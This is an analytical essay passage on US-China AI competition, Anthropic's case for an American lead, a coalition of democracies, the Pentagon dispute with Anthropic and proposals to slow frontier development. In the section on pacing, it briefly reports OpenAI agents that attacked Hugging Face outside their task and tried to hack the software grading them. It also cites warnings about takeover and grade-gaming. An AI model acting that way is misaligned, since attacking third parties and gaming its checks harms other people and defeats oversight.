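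*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025), lists instability as a problem in its own right, because governments may act on the belief that being first is decisive even if it is false. Mitre and Predd take no position on whether the first country would gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic's wording could affect what Beijing believes. Anthropic rejects the idea of a "finish line", which should reassure Beijing, but it also speaks of locking in a lead and of a "breakaway opportunity". A Chinese official could easily read these phrases as a plan for permanent superiority, although a lead of 12 to 24 months would not amount to that.

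### What China says and does

China says publicly that AI needs international rules and that the US is trying to hold China back. After Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, the commerce ministry described it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two weeks later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the US (Xinhua, 2026, *China to maintain communication with the US through AI dialogue*, in Japanese).

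The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new round began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

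Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents as the seventh of eight results. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on AI, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. According to Sputnik's *US and China launch new round of AI dialogue* (2026, in Chinese), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that work on another round of dialogue had begun and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

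Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping meets D. Trump in the Chinese city of Shenzhen* (2026, in Russian). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

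The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The evidence for this is Bessent's own account. Such an agreement would also be hard to enforce, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought.

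These agreements are meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a war, which is useful whichever country leads. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI or how many chips it uses. Bessent kept the agreements separate from the competition, and said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

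### Are both countries after the same prize?

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and treats the intelligence of models as the main area of competition. The Chinese government puts more weight on using AI. Its "AI+" programme, announced in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Anthropic also notes this priority and Beijing's interest in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. These goals reflect the government's expectation that it will gain from AI over many years.

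China's behaviour over chips is also hard to reconcile with a belief that the next two years will decide everything. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence, as China tried to build its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would want every H200 it could get. Going without them makes more sense if the government's priority is to be independent of America in the 2030s.

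Chinese companies don't necessarily share that patience. Requests for licences to sell chips to China cover millions of American chips, and Moonshot expected to slow down badly without rented ones. Some companies openly share their American rivals' goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence and human-level AI only a step towards it. China's armed forces want AI too. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists see "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the military, as a way to catch up with the US and eventually pass it.

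The two countries are competing, but there is little public evidence that China's leaders think an early lead in self-improving AI would be decisive. They may believe this privately, or they may come to believe it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The comparison is much like Amodei's own. If that view spread among China's leaders, the danger of preventive action would grow.

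### Does a large lead make Beijing readier to negotiate?

Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the US has a large advantage. In its good scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. This is plausible for some kinds of deal, because a leader has more to offer, such as safety methods or access to its models, and can accept limits on its own work without falling behind. A follower that cannot win also has less reason to neglect safety to catch up.

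A large lead could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. If both sides freeze where they are, the follower accepts permanent inferiority, and a larger gap makes the deal worse for it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any such deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal, so on their plan an AI lead is not enough by itself. China can also make threats. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, and then suspended the controls as part of a truce.

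Nuclear history offers a partial test. In 1946, while the US still had a monopoly, it offered through the Baruch Plan to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections and give up its own programme while America kept its bombs, and it tested a bomb three years later. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the US had several times as many warheads but the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The US had an advantage in 1963 as well as in 1946, so an advantage doesn't rule out agreement, but the Soviet Union signed only when its security no longer depended on American goodwill.

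The 2026 talks are weaker evidence than they seem for either side. They began when Chinese models were only three to eight months behind, so China was willing to talk without a large American lead. But China agreed to very little, and Anthropic could argue that a larger lead would have produced more. The US also tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks. Export controls and talks can therefore coexist, at least when the talks require little.

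It is unclear what China would get in return for a more ambitious deal. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the new incident channel and wants the US to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". That rules out offering chips, which Chinese AI companies badly want. China is well placed to ask for chips because it already discusses AI within the trade negotiations. Amodei could offer safety methods instead, but Anthropic already publishes many of them.

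Amodei's tone may also make agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but conceded that the study did not cover political leaders.

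Anthropic's claim about bargaining power also depends on what Beijing believes about the lead. If China's leaders think adoption matters more than having the best model, an 18-month American lead gives them little reason to make concessions. If they come to share Amodei's view of what powerful AI can do, they have a strong reason to bargain, but also to sabotage the lead or seize what they can before it grows. To make bargaining the better choice, the US would have to convince them that its lead will not become permanent, or that an agreement would protect them if it did.

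## A coalition of democracies as holder of the lead

How much China and everyone else have to fear from an AI lead depends partly on who holds it. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold it, and the last premise of Anthropic's argument is that such a coalition would use powerful AI better than an authoritarian government would. Most of this coalition does not exist yet. In 2026 the US government fell out with an ally whose machines it needs and with Anthropic.

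### From the "entente" to the coalition of 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to act before anyone has powerful AI by securing its chip supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The lead would give the coalition military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot for countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He warned that reaching his "eternal 1991" would take close cooperation between private companies and governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

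In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the military, and that the paper sets out roughly the same plan. In his June 2026 essay, he thanks Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022. Not all RAND researchers favour such a plan, however. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and says explicitly that its strategy is not one for winning the race.

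Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under the programme, the US gave other countries research reactors and training, and they promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The precedent is less encouraging than he may have intended. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the US. Atoms for Peace was also not limited to democracies. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, of which the Soviet Union was a founding member.

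In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turned the idea into something closer to terms of membership:

- Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries.
- They would defend one another against hostile AI, make enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity between them, and share intelligence gathered with AI.
- Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
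- They would coordinate their rules on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, so that a company faced compatible standards everywhere.
- They would spread AI's benefits faster, for instance by aligning how they approve new drugs, and would help developing countries to use the technology.
- They would support one another's economies if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale.

Amodei's 2026 proposal no longer lists scaling quickly. Countries would earn a share by meeting standards, instead of by backing a campaign for democracy as he proposed in 2024, so a government that is not fully democratic could qualify. He would start with like-minded democracies, admit others step by step, and ideally end with the whole world.

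In principle, the offer includes China. But its government would have to give up much of the surveillance that helps keep it in power, so its leaders might refuse the offer even if Chinese citizens welcomed it. In January 2026 Amodei had gone further and raised the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who has read both essays would probably conclude that joining means giving up one-party rule.

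### Why Amodei wants democracies to lead

In 2024 Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would by its nature favour democracy, and he worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators more. Democracies would therefore have to act to tilt the outcome in their favour.

Every dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom will refuse an order that is cruel enough. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit, and this is his main fear. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, which automated drones would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

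AI could also find a dictator's opponents before they organised. A system that could read and interpret everyone's communications might list all the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so openly. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find such a government extremely hard to overthrow.

The argument therefore relies more on people being able to correct democracies that behave badly than on democracies behaving well. Voters can remove a president and judges can overrule one, but people living under an AI-run dictatorship might never be able to correct their government. Someone could believe that the US has done more harm abroad than China and still prefer an American lead for this reason, as long as American elections and courts keep working.

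An American lead would not by itself free anyone in China. Amodei accepts that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into spheres like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no government can conquer the others but each can oppress its own people. He thinks a dominant coalition could limit such abuses as well as defend itself. In 2024 he imagined democracies giving people information channels that dictators could not block, and an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In January 2026 he also wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

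### Would the coalition make war more likely?

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to the January essay, criticizes the essay's division of countries into democracies and autocracies. It argues that how a government treats its own people is an internal matter, and that other countries should worry about whether it attacks them. By that test, it considers the US far more dangerous than China. Its examples include Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the capture of Venezuela's president, and the threat to seize Greenland. The Greenland example is the most awkward for Amodei because the island belongs to Denmark, a democracy that would be an obvious member of his coalition.

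The magazine is right that an autocratic government is not necessarily an aggressive one, and China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But the magazine does not mention Taiwan, which Beijing has never ruled out taking by force. AI could also link autocracy to aggression, because a government that no longer needs willing soldiers can start a war without persuading anyone to fight in it. That makes its past restraint a poorer guide to the future, and the same applies to a democratic government with a drone army.

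Amodei's January essay ranks the groups that might abuse powerful AI, and it puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on the body. This makes it less fair to describe his view as good countries against bad ones.

Current Affairs also says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before 1914, when a local conflict drew in one country after another. The comparison fits the June plan better than the original plan, because the June plan adds mutual defence. Alliances can also prevent wars, as NATO's supporters say it did in Europe during the Cold War, so it is unclear from history whether this one would.

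The magazine's strongest point is about the *security dilemma*, in which one country arms for its own defence, another sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Amodei could answer that a coalition that only protected its members would threaten nobody. His own proposals make that answer difficult. A government in Beijing would hardly regard uncensorable AI for dissidents, or spies working to weaken it from within, as defensive. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called the June plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". (The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the entente a "suicide race" for a different reason, which is that he expects both sides to lose control of the AI.)

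Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the coalition cuts the chance of a lasting, dominant AI dictatorship from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of a great-power war from 5% to 9%. The coalition is then worthwhile if the dictatorship would be more than two-thirds as bad as the war. If it cuts the chance of dictatorship by only one percentage point, with the same rise in the risk of war, the dictatorship would have to be more than four times as bad. Amodei thinks the dictatorship could be permanent, so he might support the coalition even in the second case. Current Affairs sees little threat from China, and therefore little for the coalition to prevent.

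A more practical objection is that the risks cross the coalition's borders. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that an engineered disease would spread to members and non-members alike. To manage such risks, he argues, governments need to see what is happening in the most dangerous places, and the countries that must obey the rules need to help write them. Both are difficult for a closed group. He notes that Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out the nuclear institutions that included rivals, and that developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits. He would begin with a United Nations process on how to verify what AI developers do.

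Ryan concedes that verification is hard. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after about a decade of negotiations. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but in January he made an exception for biological weapons, because dictators do not want mass attacks by terrorists either. The two men's positions on that subject are compatible, since countries could agree on inspections to guard against engineered diseases while a smaller group continued to restrict chips. The nuclear powers similarly had both a treaty for almost everyone and an exporters' group that controlled sensitive equipment, although that group included the Soviet Union from the start.

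### The Pentagon dispute and limits on democratic governments

If AI lets a few people do the work of an army, it weakens the safeguards in democracies too. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. Autonomous weapons and AI systems that plan strategy have legitimate military uses, so he would allow them under strict safeguards. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

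In June Amodei proposed several laws to this effect. One would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the US. Another would subject such weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. A third would stop government agencies from getting around privacy protections by buying Americans' data from private companies. A fourth would give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

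By then, Anthropic was already in court over limits of this kind. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that in early March the Pentagon told Anthropic it was now a supply-chain risk, under a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The decision threatened a $200 million contract.

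Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results on two separate designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had acted illegally. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her ruling that neither the Constitution nor the statute the government relied on allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's criticism of the administration. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* then quoted a Pentagon official who insisted that the company was still designated. The designation under another law remained in force, so he was not necessarily defying the judge.

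On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national-security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing and warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

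Critics who doubt American restraint can point out that a US administration punished Anthropic for limits that Amodei thinks help separate a democracy from a dictatorship. Amodei can reply that Anthropic sued its own government, won in one court, and kept publishing criticism, none of which a Chinese developer could safely do after refusing the army. The institutions his argument depends on worked, but slowly and incompletely, and the Pentagon was still excluding Claude nine months after the first designation.

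The dispute also shows how little one company can do to restrain a government. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon now had another supplier. A limit in one company's contract lasts only while its competitors insist on the same limit. The appeals court's worry also has some merit, because voters did not elect Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. Both points favour Amodei's June approach of putting the limits into law.

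Most of these limits protect only Americans. Anthropic's condition on surveillance covered Americans, and Amodei's proposals on drones and purchased data concern what the US government may do at home. The coalition's terms would oblige the Dutch government, for example, not to repress Dutch citizens with AI, but they contain no clear promise about what American agencies may do to Dutch citizens.

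### What allies did in 2025 and 2026

The coalition needs its allies most for chip-making equipment, where they have also done the most. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted sales of advanced equipment in 2023. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended its licensing rules to more measuring and inspection tools. That June, Taiwan began requiring export licences for sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

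Such measures can cause economic losses. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Because China can retaliate against allies, they bear part of the economic cost of a lead that mostly belongs to American companies.

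US allies have resisted American attempts to set their export policy. The Dutch government has pushed back on the MATCH Act, a US bill whose targets include immersion DUV machines, the most advanced lithography equipment that ASML can still sell to China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

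The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government had told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily Online, reported that the Dutch foreign minister had repeated the objection on a visit to Beijing, that the EU's trade commissioner had voiced serious concerns, and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the bill "extremely unwise".

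The Dutch object more to American compulsion and lost sales than to export controls themselves. The June essay is inconsistent on compulsion. Amodei writes that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, yet he praises MATCH, which would extend American rules to a Dutch company if the Dutch government did not adopt similar ones in time. The best defence of pressure is that voluntary restrictions tempt each country to hold out. If the Netherlands stopped selling immersion machines and Japan did not, Japan's Nikon, the only other major supplier, could take the orders. But a binding agreement between the Netherlands, Japan and the US would solve the same problem without one member legislating for the others.

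Cooperation on AI itself has been looser and has not followed the divide between democracies and autocracies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US and Britain declined to sign a declaration that France, India and China all signed. Britain and the US agreed a technology partnership that September, but the US paused it within three months over trade disputes. In mid-2026 the G7 discussed AI at Évian, and within weeks the United Nations held a first AI dialogue open to all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

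The nearest thing to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, calls it an "economic security coalition" in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost*. He says it is meant to protect supply chains from disruption and keep America's technology ahead. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined in January 2026. They have the money, energy and room for data centres that a supply-chain group needs. But Amodei's January essay lists non-democratic countries with large data centres as a danger, because their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI for themselves.

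### Whose lead is it?

Anthropic writes in its May 2026 paper that companies in democratic nations built the tools for AI dominance. For the hardware, this accurately describes a coalition. An American model depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, and any of those three could seriously damage the American lead by withholding its part.

Three American companies build the best models and decide who may use them and when, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Amodei's coalition would let members buy chips freely, but few could afford to build competing models. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion exceed Belgium's annual economic output. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle to become technologically independent, and suggests that their combined market size may help them more than national self-sufficiency.

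Allies therefore depend on American companies, and through them on the American government. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models made no exception for allies. The June essay's terms would not prevent another such order. Members would get chips, shared defence and economic benefits, but no guaranteed access to the best models and no vote on what the companies build. This could push allies towards China. A government that fears losing access in a dispute has a reason to prefer a Chinese open-weight model, even one several months behind, because nobody can withdraw the model once the government has downloaded it.

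An alliance can be worthwhile even when its members have unequal control. NATO's members have relied for decades on American nuclear weapons that only an American president can order used, and most judged this better than having no protection or building their own. France built its own, partly because it doubted that the US would risk New York to save Paris. An American AI lead could protect allies in the same way, and they have more to bargain with than most NATO members had, because the US cannot make frontier chips without them. They could ask for guaranteed access to models, or data centres on their own territory, in return for joint limits on equipment.

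As of December 2026, a few American companies hold the lead under partial and disputed control by the US government, and allies get what the companies and that government choose to share. This weakens the moral case for the coalition, which relies on voters and courts being able to correct whoever holds power. American voters have some influence over their government but very little over the companies, and Dutch or Korean voters have almost none over either. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in June, when he wrote that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI and compared the danger from companies to the East India Company's rule. His example of a remedy is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but its members are not accountable to voters in the US or allied countries.

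## Spending the lead on slower, safer development

A country that leads in AI can use its lead to get further ahead or to slow down without falling behind. Amodei raised the second option in January 2026, when he called the years gained through chip controls a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. By September he wanted them to start doing so, although the lead was then only a few months.

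### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly. One reason was the research feedback loop, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

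Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were so weak that studying how they might go wrong would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" to work on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) before AI reached critical levels of capability.

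Others in the industry had been moving toward similar positions. Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Anthropic's executives said over the summer that safety might require deliberately slowing development. For Anthropic, they cite *When AI builds itself*, the June paper on automated research. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July asking for the means to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories most wanted verification tools, because no company will slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

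Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
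3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He attached a condition to the second step. He wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Stan reported that, to widen that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. He expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

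Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That claim is hard to reconcile with his condition, unless the measures against China widen the lead at least as fast as the slowdown shrinks it.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose the US is six months ahead and China's pace does not depend on what American companies do. If the Americans stop completely, China draws level after six months. If they work at half speed, it takes 12 months, and at three-quarters speed it takes 24. In general, a country that works at a share *s* of its normal speed uses up a lead of *L* months in

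*L* / (1 − *s*) months

In all three cases, American companies are six months behind where they would have been by the time China catches up, so the slower countdown doesn't allow any more delay.

Most estimates from 2026 put the US lead at three to eight months, while Amodei wants an extra year or two. The shortfall is therefore between 4 months (a year of delay with an eight-month lead) and 21 months (two years with a three-month lead). Closing it only by limiting China's chips could be very hard. At the growth rates behind the earlier chip formula, if China gets every American method at once, adding 4 months to the lead means cutting China's compute by more than half, and adding 21 months means cutting it by about 99%. If China copied nothing, a cut of about a third would eventually be enough to add 4 months, and a cut of almost nine-tenths to add 21.

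Timing makes this worse, because the measures would take three to five years to have their full effect, but Amodei's worry about the botnet concerned the following 6 to 12 months. Any early slowdown would have to draw mostly on the lead that exists now.

Slowing down also shortens the US lead over China. If the US uses its whole lead on caution, both countries reach powerful AI together, which is the bipolar world that Amodei warned against in January 2025. To slow down by a year and still arrive a year ahead, the US would need a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's target range for 2028.

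The lead could last longer during a slowdown, partly because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this point to argue for slowing American companies even without China's agreement. In the simple copying model, if American research is twice as fast as Chinese research and copying closes the gap at a rate of 1 a year, the lead settles at six months. If the Americans then stop, Chinese developers have less left to copy every month, and they need about eight months to draw level. So the rule that six months of lead allows at most six months of delay is slightly too strict for a follower that relies heavily on copying.

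The second is faster research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Such a company could work at a little over half its full speed without using up any of its lead, as long as its compute advantage lasted. Parrack suggests that the US could, for instance, use twice as much compute for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security, while still slowly extending its lead.

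Extra compute should be adding to the US lead, but the lead shrank on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2026, before any American company had announced that it was slowing down. Either extra compute speeds up development less than Parrack assumes, or copying has been offsetting the gain. The index may miss part of the lead because American companies keep some models to themselves, but a government would be taking a considerable risk if it planned a slowdown on that basis.

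### Waiting periods, and what Anthropic is delaying

Amodei made the idea more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

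The speed limit targets the research feedback loop. After a company built a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to improve later ones. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime, so the rule would slow the loop without stopping it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed generously that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. His group's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are far shorter than a year or two and fit within most estimates of the current lead, although five months would exceed the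 lowest ones.

According to Lifland, Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while the rest of its research continues, and it will adopt a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. This is narrower than the reports at the end of November that Anthropic was holding back its next model until January. Delaying a pretraining run postpones work on a future model but doesn't keep a finished one off the market. The January date probably comes from the six-week delay, which ends on 11 January if counted from the date of the essay. Amodei describes the company's actions as first steps towards following his framework voluntarily.

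The six-week delay uses up very little of the lead. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and he thinks the true figure is only slightly higher. The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic repeats it with each new model, which would delay automated research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. Lifland also values the wait as practice.

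### If nobody controls the AI

All of this assumes that the leader can control the AI it builds. If it can't, the country that gets there first has no lead to spend, because the AI does not serve it. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made this objection in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, two years before Amodei called for a slowdown. His case against the entente runs roughly as follows:

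1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, may arrive soon.
2. Developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.
3. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser. If either side builds AGI that nobody can control, both lose, so this is a "suicide race".
4. People can have most of what they want from AI, including better medicine, from "tool AI" that does specific jobs under human control.
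5. The US and China therefore each have a selfish reason to impose binding safety standards on their own companies, and could then press the rest of the world to do the same.

Amodei accepts the first step, and the dispute is mostly about the second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected to the theory that powerful AI will almost inevitably seek power. He thought it relied on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models have turned out to be psychologically messier. A commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong review replied that people had carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assuming it. In November Amodei added that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than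 he argues for it.

However, Amodei conceded part of Tegmark's second step when he called for a slowdown, since he now thinks that at the present pace AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. People still disagree about how long that ability would take to catch up. If it would take a year or two, a lead of 12 to 24 months could be long enough, and Tegmark's third step fails because the winner has time to make its AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers, and no one expects the US to be that far ahead. On his view, Tegmark is right about the race whatever happens to the chip controls.

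The last two steps of Tegmark's case also have problems. People buy and use coding agents as tools, but the same agents write most of Anthropic's code and help build its next models. A rule that allowed tool AI and banned AGI would have to draw a line somewhere within this work. And even if the Chinese government had a selfish reason to regulate its own companies, it might still let one of them continue in secret, which is why Amodei worries so much about verification.

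Bauschard argues that the September essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same AI would obey the Chinese government. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei covers both possibilities. He expects Chinese projects to run the same risks of misalignment that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoid misalignment, he expects them to be able to dominate democracies militarily. But he is much more confident that American companies will avoid misalignment than the incidents of 2026 justify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

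Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, much as OpenAI's agents tried to do. His three years end in late 2029, around the earliest date by which Amodei expects his measures to have widened the lead significantly, so if Christiano is right, most of the buffer would come too late to use.

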